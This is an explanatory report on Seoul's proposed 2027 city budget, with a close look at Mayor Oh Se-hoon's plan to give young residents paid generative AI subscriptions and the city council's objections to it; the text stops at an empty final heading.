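# Seoul's 2027 budget proposal and its plan to give young people AI subscriptions

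## What Seoul proposed and who decides

On 29 October 2026 the Seoul city government proposed a 2027 budget of 55.7 trillion won (about $41.8 billion). It named two priorities, AI access for young people and housing support (Park, 2026, *Seoul's record 2027 budget bets big on AI and housing*). The city would give 500,000 residents aged 19 to 29 training and a one-year subscription to a paid generative AI service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which would cost 26.6 billion won (about $20 million) in 2027. It announced the programme in July 2026 as the "youth AI ladder" (청년 AI 사다리) and now calls it 청년 AI 성장권, roughly the "youth right to grow with AI". The city council struck out an earlier, smaller allocation in September and is due to vote on the whole budget, including the new allocation, on 16 December.

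This budget covers only the city of Seoul. South Korea's national budget for 2027 is about fifteen times larger, at 825 trillion won, and the National Assembly passed it on 2 December, as Oh Jung Eun (2026) reported in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*. The two budgets are linked because the national government runs many welfare schemes through subsidies that local governments have to match with their own money. Seoul's matching bill rises by 1.17 trillion won in 2027, according to 박 and 윤 (2026) in *서울시 내년 예산 55조7445억원…‘청년 AI·시민 주거 안정’ 중점*. That is more than a quarter of the total increase in the city's budget, and the mayor complained about it when he presented the plan.

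Mayor Oh Se-hoon belongs to the People Power Party, the main national opposition party. In June 2026 he became the first person to win a fifth term in the office. Jung (2026), in *Seoul Mayor Oh defies exit poll to win reelection*, put his share at 49.15% with nearly all the votes counted, after an exit poll had pointed to defeat. Oh's party holds 38 of the 118 seats on the Seoul Metropolitan Council, and the Democratic Party, the ruling party nationally, holds the other 80. 김 (2026), in *55.7조 예산안 띄운 오세훈…'청년 AI 성장권' 시의회 문턱 넘을까*, called that split the biggest variable in whether the budget passes.

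There had also been some doubt about how long Oh would stay in office. A trial court had convicted him of breaking the political funds law, on the charge that he had a backer pay for opinion polls before the 2021 by-election, and the sentence would have removed him as mayor if upheld. The Seoul High Court acquitted him on 23 October, six days before the presentation. The special prosecutor plans to appeal to the Supreme Court, but one city official told 김 (2026), in *오세훈 '2심 무죄'에 한숨 돌린 서울시…"역점사업 추진 탄력 기대"*, that the acquittal would help advance the mayor's main projects, including the AI subscription programme.

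### The totals

The exact headline figure, 55.7445 trillion won, is a gross total that overstates what the city will actually spend. A Korean local government keeps a general account for ordinary public services and special accounts for public enterprises and for purposes with their own earmarked revenue. *제12대 의정활동 지원을 위한 예산 가이드북*, a handbook for members of the council of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul (경기도의회), explains that every receipt and payment must go into the budget in full. Money that moves from one account to another is therefore counted twice. If the city collects 100 won in tax, moves it from the general account into a housing account, and spends it there on a flat, both accounts record 100 won going out. The gross total is 200 won, although the city has spent only 100 won on the flat.

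The net total, which excludes double counting, is 50.1906 trillion won for 2027, up 8.9% on 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *서울시, 내년 예산 55.7조 편성⋯"채무 안 늘리고 투자 확대"*. Double counting therefore makes up about a tenth of the headline figure.

Without transfers to the education office and Seoul's district governments, and without the cost of running the administration, 31.5752 trillion won remains for policy programmes, up 9%. This figure is closer to what a mayor can shape, though it still includes a great deal of welfare spending that national law requires. 박 (2026), in *시의회 예결위 본심사…서울 ‘한강버스‧기후동행카드’ 예산 따질 것*, put the total before the council at 72.2712 trillion won, which includes the education office's budget because the council votes on it at the same time as the city's. That total counts the city's transfers to the education office twice, since they appear in both budgets.

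Oh's main fiscal claim was that the city could expand its investment without adding to its debt. This is consistent with the city's own forecast, in which debt falls very slightly, from 11.5695 trillion won at the end of 2026 to 11.5690 trillion at the end of 2027. The debt is about a fifth of the gross budget.

The city groups its spending plans under five headings, which translate roughly as opportunity and vitality, stable housing, growing together, health and safety, and the remaking of urban space. Spending across these headings that carries Oh's longtime label "walking with the vulnerable" (약자와의 동행) totals 17.6892 trillion won, up 13.1%. The largest item 김 listed under that label is 4.8054 trillion won in livelihood, medical and education benefits for poor households, a rise of 953.1 billion won. Another 780.6 billion won would pay for public jobs for older people, disabled people and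 people on low incomes. A 143.4 billion won package for marriage, childbirth and child-rearing would, among other things, give one million won to each couple that registers a marriage and double the monthly child allowance to 200,000 won. A much smaller item, at 1.3 billion won, is a new savings scheme in which 10,000 people nearing retirement would each save at least 80,000 won a month and the city would add 20,000 won.

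### Whether it is a record

Park called the proposal a record, and it is one among original budgets (본예산), the budgets that a council adopts before the year begins. It exceeds the 2026 original budget, which works out to about 51.48 trillion won, by 4.2667 trillion won, or 8.3%.

But the original budget usually changes during the year. A city can ask its council for a supplementary budget (추경), and Seoul did so twice in 2026. 김 (2026) reported in *서울시, 2.8조 규모 추경안 편성…'민생·미래·안전'에 8100억 투입* that the year's total had reached 53.7674 trillion won by August and that the city was asking for 2.8061 trillion more. The council approved nearly all of it in September. That raised the 2026 total to 56.5727 trillion won, according to 손 (2026) in *오세훈표 청년 정책 ‘AI 성장권 지원’, 서울시의회서 결국 전액 삭감*. The "record" 2027 proposal is 828 billion won, or about 1.5%, below Seoul's current budget.

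Comparing the original budgets for 2026 and 2027 is the fairer way to judge how the city's plans have grown, because 2027 will very likely have supplementary budgets too, as 2026 did, when they added almost 10%. Two-thirds of the August request, about 1.87 trillion won, went to legally required payments, chiefly the shares of the previous year's settled accounts that Seoul owes to its districts and the education office, and deposits in its stabilisation and housing funds. That money funded no new programmes for residents. Still, the word "record" could mislead readers into thinking that Seoul will start January with more money than it had in the autumn.

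### What "priority" amounts to

The AI subscription programme accounts for 26.6 billion won, which is about 0.05% of the gross budget, or a little over four hours of the city's planned spending for 2027. It is also less than 0.1% of either the net total or the policy total, so the word "priority" needs more care. The table lists some of the other budget lines that 김, 박 and 윤 reported.

| Budget line for 2027 | Amount (won) | Share of gross total |
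|---|---|---|
| Welfare for vulnerable groups | 17.6892 trillion | 31.7% |
| Housing | 2.5094 trillion | 4.5% |
| Public jobs | 780.6 billion | 1.4% |
| Refunds of public transport fares | 747.8 billion | 1.3% |
| Five urban rail lines | 138.3 billion | 0.25% |
| Park in the Sewoon district | 123.2 billion | 0.22% |
| Health programme (손목닥터 9988) | 58.9 billion | 0.11% |
| Arts complex on Nodeul Island | 53.3 billion | 0.10% |
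| Training of AI specialists | 46 billion | 0.08% |
| Online learning for disadvantaged pupils (서울런) | 26.7 billion | 0.05% |
| AI subscription programme | 26.6 billion | 0.05% |
| Student internships | 22.3 billion | 0.04% |
| Night markets | 10.5 billion | 0.02% |

Some budget lines overlap, so adding their shares together would count some spending twice. The welfare total, for instance, includes public jobs and may include some housing support for poor households.

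Judged by size alone, housing could reasonably be called a priority, but AI could not. Judged by new money, the priority would be welfare, whose budget rises 13.1%, or about two trillion won. That is close to half of the city's total increase and about 77 times the cost of the AI subscription programme.

This test is somewhat unfair, because law fixes much of a city's spending and no mayor could shift a third of the budget into AI. It is fairer to compare the programme with other items that Oh was free to propose or leave out, and among those its cost is middling. It costs almost exactly as much as the online learning service for disadvantaged pupils, half as much as the arts complex on Nodeul Island, and two and a half times as much as the night markets. It stands out for the number of people it would reach and for its place at the front of the city's announcement. It is a priority in that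 the mayor has put a good deal of political effort into it, but its budget is small. Cutting it would free very little money for anything else, so the argument about it is mostly about whether the idea is sound.

The proposal also funds internships and AI training for young people. The city wants to put 22.3 billion won into 서울영커리언스, which places university students in company internships, and raise the number of places from 1,800 to 2,700. A further 46 billion won would go to 청년취업사관학교, a job-training academy for young adults, to train 4,500 AI specialists. Together, the two programmes would spend 68.3 billion won on 7,200 people, while the AI subscription programme would spend 26.6 billion won on half a million, so most of the money would still go to intensive help for a few. Oh has talked of linking the programmes so that someone could practise with a subscription and then spend some months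 in an internship.

### How the council decides

The city delivered its proposal to the council on 30 October, ahead of the legal deadline of 11 November, and the council opened its regular session on 2 November. Audits of the city administration took up most of that month. From 20 November the standing committees, each covering its own policy area, did a first review of the budget. On 2 December the proposal moved to the special committee on budget and accounts (the budget committee), which reviews all of it over two weeks. According to the Gyeonggi Provincial Council's handbook, a budget committee questions the city's bureaus one by one, can have a small subcommittee make the final adjustments to the figures, and then reports to the full council, which votes on the total.

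Park Yu-jin, a Democrat, chairs the budget committee. In an interview on 1 December, Park said the committee would look again at projects criticised in the autumn audits, such as the city's river buses, and would make bold adjustments where a city scheme duplicates one the national government pays for. Park gave the city's public transport card as an example. The 2027 budget allocates about 28 times as much to public transport refunds as to the AI subscription programme.

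The vote on 16 December falls on the legal deadline for a city or province of Seoul's rank, fifteen days before the new year. The session runs until 23 December, and nothing automatic happens if the council is a few days late, but a delay has real consequences if it lasts until 1 January.

The Local Autonomy Act, which governs every Korean province, city and district, determines what the council may do with the proposal. Only the mayor can draft a budget. The council can lower or remove any item on its own, but under Article 142 it needs the mayor's consent to raise an item or add a new one. The city of Yeongcheon used this rule in December 2025, when it refused to consent to increases its council had made to the 2026 budget and announced that it would send them back, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *City Requests Reconsideration, Disagrees with Council's Budget Increases*.

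Under the rule, the Democrats can end the AI subscription programme on their own, but they need Oh's agreement to add to the housing budget. On 23 November a housing committee of the party's Seoul branch called for the housing supply budget to be restored to its 2026 level during the review, according to 이데일리's *與 서울 주택공급특위 "서울시, 내년 공급 예산 올해 수준 회복하라"* (2026). Each side therefore has something the other wants, and a bargain would be the obvious solution, though neither has publicly proposed one.

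The two sides may have traded concessions in September, despite their public anger. The items that 손 listed as cut from the supplementary budget, including the AI money, add up to about 6.2 billion won. But the council passed a total only about 0.8 billion won below what the city had requested. More than five billion won must therefore have gone into other items, presumably with the city's consent.

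If the council removes the programme again, Oh has 20 days from receiving the budget to ask it to reconsider. Article 121 allows this when a budget contains spending the city cannot carry out, or when the council cuts legally required spending or emergency repairs after a disaster, so it does not cover AI subscriptions. Oh would have to use Article 120, which lets a mayor return any decision that exceeds the council's powers, breaks the law or seriously harms the public interest. Oh might argue that removing the programme seriously harms the public interest.

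The council could then confirm its decision if more than half of its members attended and two-thirds of those present voted for it. With all 118 members present, that would take 79 votes. The Democrats have 80 seats, or 67.8%, so they could lose one vote and still prevail, but not two. Oh would need 40 votes to block the council, and his party has 38.

Oh described his own position much like this on 27 October. As 김 (2026) reported in *오세훈 "청년 AI 지원, 시의회가 거절…내년 재추진"*, he said that he cannot go ahead if the council says no, that he can do nothing more if it refuses a second request, and that his party holds less than a third of the seats. This slightly understates his legal options, because he can request reconsideration and two Democratic defectors would be enough for the request to succeed. But that would only undo the council's decision to cut, and the city would presumably still need a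 majority to vote for spending the money.

A lawsuit is no more promising. Article 120, whose English title from the Ministry of the Interior and Safety (2023) includes "Filing of Lawsuit", lets a mayor challenge a confirmed decision in the Supreme Court if it breaks the law. Seoul has won such a case, over an ordinance the council passed in December 2020 to fix the scale of the city's subsidies for education. The mayor's side objected that the ordinance intruded on the power to draft the budget, but the council passed it again a year later. In June 2022 the Supreme Court declared the second vote void, in 대법원's *조례안재의결무효확인* (2022). That ordinance told the mayor what to put into future budgets, whereas a council that removes an item from the budget in front of it is using a power it plainly has.

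If no budget passes by the end of the year, Article 146 lets the mayor keep spending along the lines of the previous year's budget until the council votes, for three purposes: to maintain institutions and facilities that exist under a law or ordinance, to meet legal obligations to pay, and to continue projects that an earlier budget has already approved. The city would keep paying benefits and salaries and building rail lines already under construction. Most planned increases in existing schemes would have to wait, as would new schemes, including the AI subscription programme, for which the council has never approved any money. Oh therefore has nothing to gain on this item from a deadlock, which would leave the programme unfunded, just as a cut would, and would also delay the new money for housing.

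## The city's case for paying for AI subscriptions

Oh promised this programme before he won the election. His main reason, then and now, is that how well a young person can use AI should not depend on how much money their family has. The plan began as an offer of free accounts, and by October the city had added coaching, company projects and certificates.

### From campaign pledge to budget item

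On 29 May 2026, days before the vote, Oh announced a package of youth policies that dealt mostly with housing. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Oh Sehoon Pledges Youth Housing and AI Access Support* (2026), he also planned to take applications from 500,000 young people and give them public AI accounts. He named job seekers, university students, start-up freelancers, young people who have withdrawn from social life, and those "preparing for independence", a Korean term for young people leaving care. He also promised better access to AI at libraries, youth centres and universities. The figure has stayed at 500,000, although the city did not survey demand until August and the council later complained that the number had no clear basis.

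On 9 June the city opened applications for a much smaller scheme, Seoul Learn AI, a platform for members of 서울런, the online learning service for disadvantaged pupils, who are of high-school age or older. The Asia Business Daily's *Use ChatGPT for Free with Seoul Learn* put the number of participants at up to 1,000. Each would get support worth 20,000 won a month for up to nine months, and access to nine paid services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scheme also includes training in AI ethics and an assessment of participants' skills every three months. It is close to a trial run of the larger programme, and it serves the kind of young people Oh most wants to help. If the scheme has kept to its schedule, the city should already have its first results, which would be useful evidence for the council.

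At his inauguration on 1 July, Oh promised an "AI basic right" (AI 기본권) for 500,000 young people, along with 310,000 homes by 2031 and seven urban rail lines, the news site 인사이트 reported. The next day he presented the plan at City Hall as the "youth AI ladder", the first youth policy of his new term. Its two strategies were to guarantee the basic right and to raise a generation of "AI natives". The plan offered subscriptions, study spaces and tailored training, according to 이 (2026) in *오세훈 첫 청년정책 'AI 사다리'…"핵심 인재 육성, 글로벌 톱3 도약 성장판*.

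Oh spoke that day of helping any young person, whatever their means. But *서울시, '청년 AI 기본권' 추진…모든 청년에 생성형 AI 무료 지원* (정, 2026) pointed out that the city had not yet set the start date, the scope or the rules on who could apply. It was still negotiating with the suppliers, most likely OpenAI and Google. Oh's model was California State University, where OpenAI provides ChatGPT to about 500,000 students. He told reporters he wanted terms from at least two companies so that each participant could choose between them, the newspaper 이투데이 reported.

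He repeated the promise of a basic right on 20 July, at an event for graduates of the city's job-training academy. He said that differences in wealth should not turn into differences in how people can plan their future in the age of AI. He expected the talks with Google and other companies to finish soon, according to the news site 아이뉴스24.

In August the city asked for 5.6 billion won in the supplementary budget to begin the programme, and surveyed young people about their demand for it. *서울 청년 86.7% “AI 사다리 참여 희망”…AI 이용권 가장 필요* (정, 2026) reported on 7 September that 86.7% of 6,114 respondents wanted to take part. Four days later the council removed the money. Oh responded angrily that political interests had hacked the budget to pieces. In remarks carried by 서울신문, he said the cut had not only delayed the start but also taken away time in which young people could have had an opportunity.

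The city presented a revised plan on 27 October, at a City Hall event where young people described how they used AI. Oh said he hoped participants would help him persuade the council by showing how badly they needed the policy. The city included the plan in its 2027 budget proposal two days later.

### A right or a voucher

The name "ladder" comes from Oh's favourite metaphor. At a youth policy fair on 10 July, he said his goal and dream was to make Seoul a city of "ladders of opportunity", where young people compete from the same starting line whatever their parents' background, 서울신문 reported.

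"Basic right" is a much bigger claim, because 기본권 is the ordinary Korean word for a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech. People do not have to apply for a limited number of places to have such a right, and a city cannot create one through a budget item that its council can drop the following year.

The current name, 청년 AI 성장권, is more modest and ambiguous. 청년 means young people and 성장 means growth. The last syllable, 권, can stand for the Chinese character 權, meaning a right, as in 기본권 (basic right), or 券, meaning a ticket or voucher, as in 상품권 (gift voucher). A Korean reader could therefore take the name to mean young people's right to grow with AI, or a voucher for growing with AI. The city's word for the subscription, 이용권, has the same double meaning, since it can be a right to use something or a pass for using it.

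The ambiguity fits the programme, intentionally or not, because Oh argues for it as a right, but the budget would fund something much more like a voucher, with a fixed number of places and an end date after a year. The new name was already in use by September, when it appeared in the headline of 손's report on the cut.

### Who would get what

Park reported that disadvantaged applicants get priority and that other residents aged 19 to 29 can take the remaining places. Seoul has more than a million residents in this age range, so if most of them applied, many would not get a subscription. The city has not announced whether it would choose among applicants without priority by lottery, order of application or another method.

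Each participant would get what the city calls a "high-performance" generative AI service for a year. The city is still negotiating for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the talks have gone badly since the September cut, and Oh has warned that the price may rise above the roughly $2.50 per user he had hoped for. It is therefore uncertain whether participants will still have a choice of service.

Most of the city's October announcement concerns how people would use the subscription. Park Ju-hee, the official in charge of youth planning, said at the briefing that the city would do more than hand out access. Under the plan, participants would choose a purpose (studying, exploring careers, finding a job or starting a business), work on related tasks, get feedback from an AI system and take training at their own level. For example, someone who wanted to open an online shop might use the subscription to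 draft a market survey, get automatic comments on it, and then take a class that addressed the draft's weaknesses.

Participants could go on to projects that tackle real problems for companies, small shops and public bodies. The city also plans hackathons and a contest for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. It would certify completed training and tasks with digital badges and help participants build a portfolio to show employers. Disadvantaged participants would have their own coordinator and trainers who come to them. The plan also includes expert mentoring, according to the news agency 뉴스핌.

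Few participants could move on to the city's company internships, although Oh hopes they will. Even if subscribers filled all 2,700 places, only about one subscriber in 185 would get an internship. The internships are for university students, which leaves out many of the people Oh named in May.

The city had announced some of these additions, including the training, before the council's cut. The July announcement included tailored training, and on 6 August the city said it would connect AI training with work experience, jobs and start-ups, 이데일리 reported. The October plan seems to add the tasks with automatic feedback, the badges and the coordinators, and it makes the earlier promises more specific. It is a real improvement on the July plan, when the city had not yet decided who could apply.

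The plan still lacks many details. 김 expected the council's review to cover the terms on which participants could use the AI services, how the training would be run, and the standards for judging whether the programme had worked. The city has also not announced who counts as disadvantaged, whether participants must do any training to keep their subscription, whether people who already pay for one may apply, or what happens when the year ends.

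The most important gap is that the city has not said which version of the service it would provide, so nobody can say how much better it would be than the free one. The case for the programme depends on participants getting something they could not get for free. AI companies usually sell several paid tiers, with different models and usage limits, and a cheap one may be only slightly better than the free tier.

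### The argument in steps

Oh has made his case in speeches, a Facebook post and answers to reporters, never as one worked-out argument. Put together, his statements amount to this:

1. The strongest AI tools cost money.
2. Young people differ in what they can pay, so some make do with free tools or go without.
3. Using strong tools makes people better at working with AI, and that skill affects their studies, their chances of being hired and their chances of founding a business.
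4. A gap in this skill at the start of a career tends to last, and it is unfair if it comes from a difference in wealth.
5. The labour market is changing so fast that a delay of a few months matters.
6. The city should therefore pay for the tools, and should do it now.

This argument is reasonable, and most of it can be tested. The companies' price lists confirm that the strongest tools cost money, although the case for the programme depends on how much a paying user gains over a free one. To support the claim that cost holds young people back, Oh wrote on Facebook on 2 July that six in ten university students give up on subscribing to the latest AI because of the expense, and he warned of an "AI caste system" if the city did nothing, according to 백 (2026), in *오세훈 "대학생 10명 중 6명이 AI 구독 포기…'AI 신분제' 방치 않겠다"*. A good survey could confirm or correct that figure. Some people who attended the October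 event also said that subscription fees were a considerable burden. That may well be true for them, but the city held the event to win support, so their comments cannot show how common the problem is.

The claim about skill is the most important part of the city's case, and it depends on three conditions. A paid subscription has to lead people to use AI more, or for harder work, than they would with a free tool. They have to learn something from that use, and teachers, employers or customers have to value what they learn. If any of these conditions fails, the subscription is little more than a gift. The October additions make the most sense as an attempt to help people learn from using AI, since they may learn more from set tasks and feedback than from an account they are given without help.

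The city has some evidence that training helps, though it comes from a very different programme. In 2025 its job-training academy ran courses with Microsoft, Intel and Salesforce. The Asia Business Daily's *Oh Sehun Inspects AI Education Sites* reported an employment rate of 86% for the first group, or 69 of the 80 graduates available for work. More than 300 people had applied for 120 places, and 86 graduated. As a share of all 120 places, the employment rate would be about 58%. That may still be a good result, but these were selected applicants on an intensive course with company instructors, and many might have found work anyway. It would be a mistake to expect similar results from giving half a million people a subscription and some training.

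The programme could produce far better evidence. If there are more applicants than places, the city could assign the places left after the disadvantaged group has been served through a lottery. A year later, it could compare the grades, job offers and earnings of applicants who won a place with those of applicants who did not. Because only chance would have separated the two groups, any large difference between them would probably be due to the programme. The study would cost little compared with the subscriptions and would let the city answer the council's doubts. The city has not announced a plan to do this.

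Whether an early gap lasts is also a factual question, but it would take years to answer. Oh told reporters on 2 July that a gap in AI skills among job seekers would follow them for the rest of their lives. That is a strong prediction about a technology that users have had to relearn every few months. Someone who starts a year late may catch up quickly, especially if the tools become easier to use. The best argument for Oh's claim seems to be that a first job often shapes later ones, so a short disadvantage at that stage could have long effects even if the skill gap soon closed.

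The claim that such a gap would be unfair is a value judgement that no survey can prove, but few people in this dispute seem to reject it. The Democrats on the council have said they support the programme's aims.

### Fairness and growth

Oh also argues that the plan would help the city's economy. When he met young founders on 10 August, he called the basic right a first step towards an AI industry in Seoul. He said young people who use AI would become entrepreneurs who build it, and some of their companies would eventually compete worldwide, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Oh Se-hoon Meets Young AI Startup CEOs*. In July he promised a test site in the Suseo area for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, and said it would create openings for the academy's graduates.

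The arguments from fairness and from growth support different programmes. If the city wants to close a gap caused by wealth, it should give subscriptions to people who cannot afford them. Giving one to a student who already pays for ChatGPT only saves the student or their parents some money. If the city wants to produce founders, it should look for the people who would do most with the tools, rich or poor, and 500,000 places is probably far too many.

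The arguments from fairness and growth also depend on different results. Suppose two people apply for one job, and the one with an AI subscription gets it because of better AI skills. If the city gives the other applicant a subscription too, the contest becomes fairer, which is enough for the fairness argument, but there is still only one job. The growth argument holds only if participants do something they would not otherwise have done, such as starting a company that hires people.

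As a compromise, the current plan gives disadvantaged applicants priority and extra help but lets the rest of the age group apply too. A simple age rule is cheaper to run than a means test for everyone, and it does not mark participants out as poor. A large order also gives the city more bargaining power. But the fairness argument weakens as more places go to people who would have paid anyway, and the city has not published an estimate of how many such people there would be.

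### Why now

Oh has stressed the need for speed much more since the cut. On 27 October he said the council had simply let six months of enormous change go by. Two days later he told reporters that "even a delay of a few months could make a decisive difference", because jobs and workplaces were changing quickly.

In July Oh promised to put the money in the year-end budget and start the programme by early 2027. The supplementary budget would have brought the start forward, and on 10 August he spoke of visible results within a month or two, according to 서울신문. The cut therefore delayed the programme by some months compared with the August plan, but not compared with the July promise. If the council approves the money on 16 December, a start in early 2027 is still possible, although Oh has said he is not confident of it.

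Because of the delay, people who turn 30 before the programme opens will never get a subscription from it. The age range covers eleven years, so about one in eleven eligible residents passes the upper limit each year. Others will have looked for their first job in the autumn of 2026 without a subscription. Oh's complaint that the council took away young people's time, and did not just move a date, is fair for both groups if the subscription would have helped them.

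For most of the age group, the harm from a delay is harder to see. A 20-year-old would get a year of ChatGPT starting the following spring instead of in the autumn, possibly with a better model. The wait matters only if the benefit comes quickly and is difficult to make up later. Rapid change does not settle this in Oh's favour, because if six months can transform the workplace, skills from a one-year subscription may be out of date soon after it ends. The city would then have to explain why one year is enough.

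According to Oh, the companies had agreed to a very low price before September but withdrew it when the delay kept the city from meeting its side of the deal.

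## The council majority's case for waiting

The Democratic councillors who caused that delay said they shared the programme's aim, but objected that the city had asked for money before it had finished the plan. Park Yu-jin, who chairs the budget committee, said in an interview with the newspaper 헤럴드경제 on 6 November that explaining why a policy is needed is separate from checking the plan for carrying it out, and that even a well-meant scheme can go wrong if the city prepares it badly.

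The argument is strongest when it holds that a late start is easier to put right than a bad contract. If the council waits a few months, most young people get the same subscription a few months later, though those who turn 30 in the meantime lose out. If it approves a half-finished plan, the city signs up for half a million accounts and may learn only after the money is spent that many went to people who already paid for one or hardly used it.

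### The September cut

The city sent its supplementary budget to the council on 10 August, including 5.625 billion won for the AI subscription programme. That is 11,250 won (about $8) for each of 500,000 people. The 2027 proposal allows 53,200 won each, so the August money would probably have covered only the first few months of a one-year subscription. 김 reported in October that the city called this the budget for a pilot. A pilot normally tests a scheme on a small group, but this one already included all 500,000 places. If the council had approved it, members would have found it hard to refuse the much larger sum due in the next budget.

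Councillors had a month to review the request. Members of both parties argued over the AI money into the night of 10 September. The next day the Democrats on the budget committee pushed through a cut of the entire amount, and the full council confirmed it that afternoon, 뉴스핌 reported. Park said everyone on the committee agreed with the programme's direction. But Park said that because money was limited, the city should first work out "who should get what support, and how", according to 손.

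The AI money made up about nine-tenths of the cuts that 손 listed. The rest were 288 million won for storm protection and maintenance at the river bus piers, 132 million for two schemes to support industrial districts, 100 million for planning a footbridge over the Han River, and 24 million for healthy meals for young people.

Oh's other new flagship, the "night economy", which is meant to get people out and spending after dark, fared better. Six items totalling about 2.1 billion won passed as the city had drafted them, including 1.2 billion for outdoor night markets, 290 million for a festival on Namsan, the mountain in central Seoul, and 200 million for a firefly garden. The city had asked for 4.4 billion won for the night economy in all, and Kim later wrote that the council had cut some of it.

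This is some evidence against the idea that the Democrats were cutting whatever had Oh's name on it, since night markets would have been an easy target. The list 김 gave of their priorities for the November audits includes the river buses, several redevelopment schemes, the collapse of an overpass and missing steel bars at a railway station, but not the AI subscription programme. However, they planned those audits with their party's members of the National Assembly and its Seoul branch, so they were hardly neutral. They also may not have held every item to the same standard. For example, it is unclear whether anyone surveyed the demand for a firefly garden.

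### Prior consultation

The most concrete objection was that the city had not completed its prior consultation. Since 2013, Article 26 of the Framework Act on Social Security has required local governments to consult the national government, through the Ministry of Health and Welfare, before starting or changing a social security scheme. *지자체 사회보장제도 신설·변경 협의 안건 분석 결과와 시사점* (조 and 현, 2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop new schemes from duplicating existing ones or leaving gaps between them, and to settle in advance how a scheme will affect public finances and service delivery. It also found that consultation requests had risen since 2020, and faster from 2023, partly because local governments had become more aware of the legal requirement.

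Prior consultation is routine for youth schemes. *사회보장사업 사전협의제도에 기반한 지방자치단체 청년 고용 관련 사업 현황 및 과제* (송 and 황, 2024) examined 170 local youth employment schemes that completed it between 2021 and 2023, about one a week across the country.

Consultation can also go badly. In August 2016 the city, then under a Democratic mayor, paid the first round of a new youth allowance without the ministry's agreement, and the ministry, under a conservative government, cancelled the scheme the next day. Oh, a People Power Party mayor, now needs to consult a government run by the Democrats, so he might reasonably worry that his opponents control part of his timetable.

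Even so, the objection is a good one. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, and anyone with the paperwork can check it. If the council had approved the money in September, the city could not properly have spent any of it until the consultation was finished. Oh's supporters could answer that the council could have withheld the money temporarily instead of deleting it. But if the ministry had asked for changes to who was eligible, the cost would have changed too, so it made sense to settle the consultation first.

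There seems to be no public report that the city has since completed the consultation. Kim described the revised plan in detail in October and again in November, but did not mention a result from the ministry. This objection stands until the city announces one. It should also be the easiest to resolve, because the council only needs to see the ministry's reply.

### The 500,000 places and the late survey

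Park objected that the city had surveyed demand only after it submitted the August budget. Park argued that it should first have found out how many people needed help, which services they wanted and how they would use them, and then decided how much to budget.

The order is right this time, because the survey came well before the 2027 proposal. On timing alone, the city has answered the objection.

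The survey still does not explain the figure of 500,000 places. The city counted answers from people aged 19 to 39, as 정 reported, although the programme stops at 29. If the 86.7% who wanted to take part were typical of the more than one million residents aged 19 to 29, at least 870,000 people would want a place. A count of only those who need a paid service and cannot afford one might be far lower. Neither method gives 500,000, and the city would have to explain why it chose a figure between the two.

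The 500,000 figure is most likely a round number from a campaign. It also happens to match the size of the California State University scheme that Oh later cited as his model. Politicians often choose targets this way, and an inexact target can still be useful. But the number of places largely determines the cost of the contract, so the council is entitled to ask where the figure came from. The October plan kept the same figure, and the objection remains unanswered.

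Park also questioned the age limit. The plan covers people only up to age 29, though many people in their early thirties are also looking for work or changing careers. Park asked the city to explain the limit and compare it with the age range it uses for youth policy in general, but did not ask it to include everyone. In its own survey, the city counted people up to 39 as young.

Any age limit will seem arbitrary to someone who has just passed it, so this is a weaker objection than the one about numbers. The city could say that people in their twenties are more likely to be looking for a first job, which is when Oh thinks a gap in AI skills does the most damage. That would be a reasonable answer, but the city does not seem to have given it, and it kept the same limit in October.

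### Eligibility and delivery

In September the Democrats also complained that the city had not decided who would get the subscriptions or how it would provide them. They wanted the city to fill in the details and resubmit the programme in the original budget, 김 reported. Councillors have nearly seven weeks between delivery of the original budget and the final vote, compared with one month for the supplementary budget.

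The city did much of what they asked. After the cut it gathered opinions from young people, experts, companies and universities, according to 김, and the October plan improved most on this point. On 6 November Park asked whether a subscription was enough by itself and suggested adding training to help people find work, but the city had published a plan with such training ten days earlier.

In the interview, Park discussed the September plan and what a future one should contain, but did not say whether the new October plan was good enough. If the majority's real demand was for training and a clearer purpose, it has largely got what it wanted, and it would help the city to hear it say so.

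Most of the remaining gaps concern the subscription itself. The city could decide now who counts as disadvantaged and how to choose among the other applicants, but it needs OpenAI and Google to settle which version of the service recipients would get. The city and the council may be deadlocked on this. The council wants definite terms before it approves the money, but the companies may not want to commit again before it does, since they have already made one offer that came to nothing.

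The city could address this by publishing a minimum standard, such as a specific model and usage limit, and promising to spend nothing if no company meets it. The council could then judge the service without knowing the supplier. Neither side seems to have suggested this.

Park also argued that strict scrutiny can get the city better terms, since the city does not have to accept a company's first offer just because a project is large. That is often true of public contracts, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise in this case. Oh says the companies withdrew their low price after the cut. He is describing private talks and has an interest in blaming the council, but nobody has reported a better offer.

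Park's last test is whether the programme changes participants' lives, regardless of how many participants the city can advertise. The October plan does not meet this test. Its digital badges would show that people took part, but not that they learned anything useful or found work because of the programme.

### What Oh and his party replied

Oh complained about the lost time and also attacked the majority's reasons. 손 reported that on the day of the vote, Oh wrote on social media that the council had failed to identify any clear and serious problem, labelled the programme shoddy without evidence, and then cut all of it. He called this an outrage by the majority. He later asked what party politics had to do with youth policy.

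The city had not completed the prior consultation required by law, so the claim that the Democrats found no serious problem is wrong on that point. The claim is fairer about their other objections, which were about preparation and most of which the city could fix within a few months. The Democrats did not argue that the programme would harm anyone or that AI subscriptions are useless.

Oh has a better point about the size of the cut. The council could have left enough money for a pilot with perhaps 20,000 disadvantaged young people, which would have produced evidence for the current debate. Park's reasons explain why the council did not approve the whole sum, but not why it approved nothing. The unfinished consultation might explain that, because even a small pilot would presumably have had to wait for it to finish.

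The People Power Party councillors made a different complaint. Their spokesperson, Choi Won-seon, said on 11 September that the Democrats had cut the money and then held a forum on supporting AI policy for young people, 헤럴드경제 reported. Choi thought this inconsistent, because a forum does little good without a budget. Choi argued that AI skills affect young people's chances of finding work or starting a business, and that the council should reconsider the funding. The party promised to keep demanding that the council restore the money.

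The charge of inconsistency is not very convincing. If the Democrats liked the aim but disliked the plan, it made sense to hold a forum, although it would have been more useful before the vote.

Choi's statement also supports the other side's case. In it, the party criticised the Democrats for reviving a public jobs scheme for disabled people without first studying what the old one had achieved. The party said the council should check whether publicly funded schemes lead to skills and lasting jobs. Park wants to know something very similar about the AI subscription programme, so each party seems to want evidence first when the other proposes the spending.

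### Overlap with national schemes

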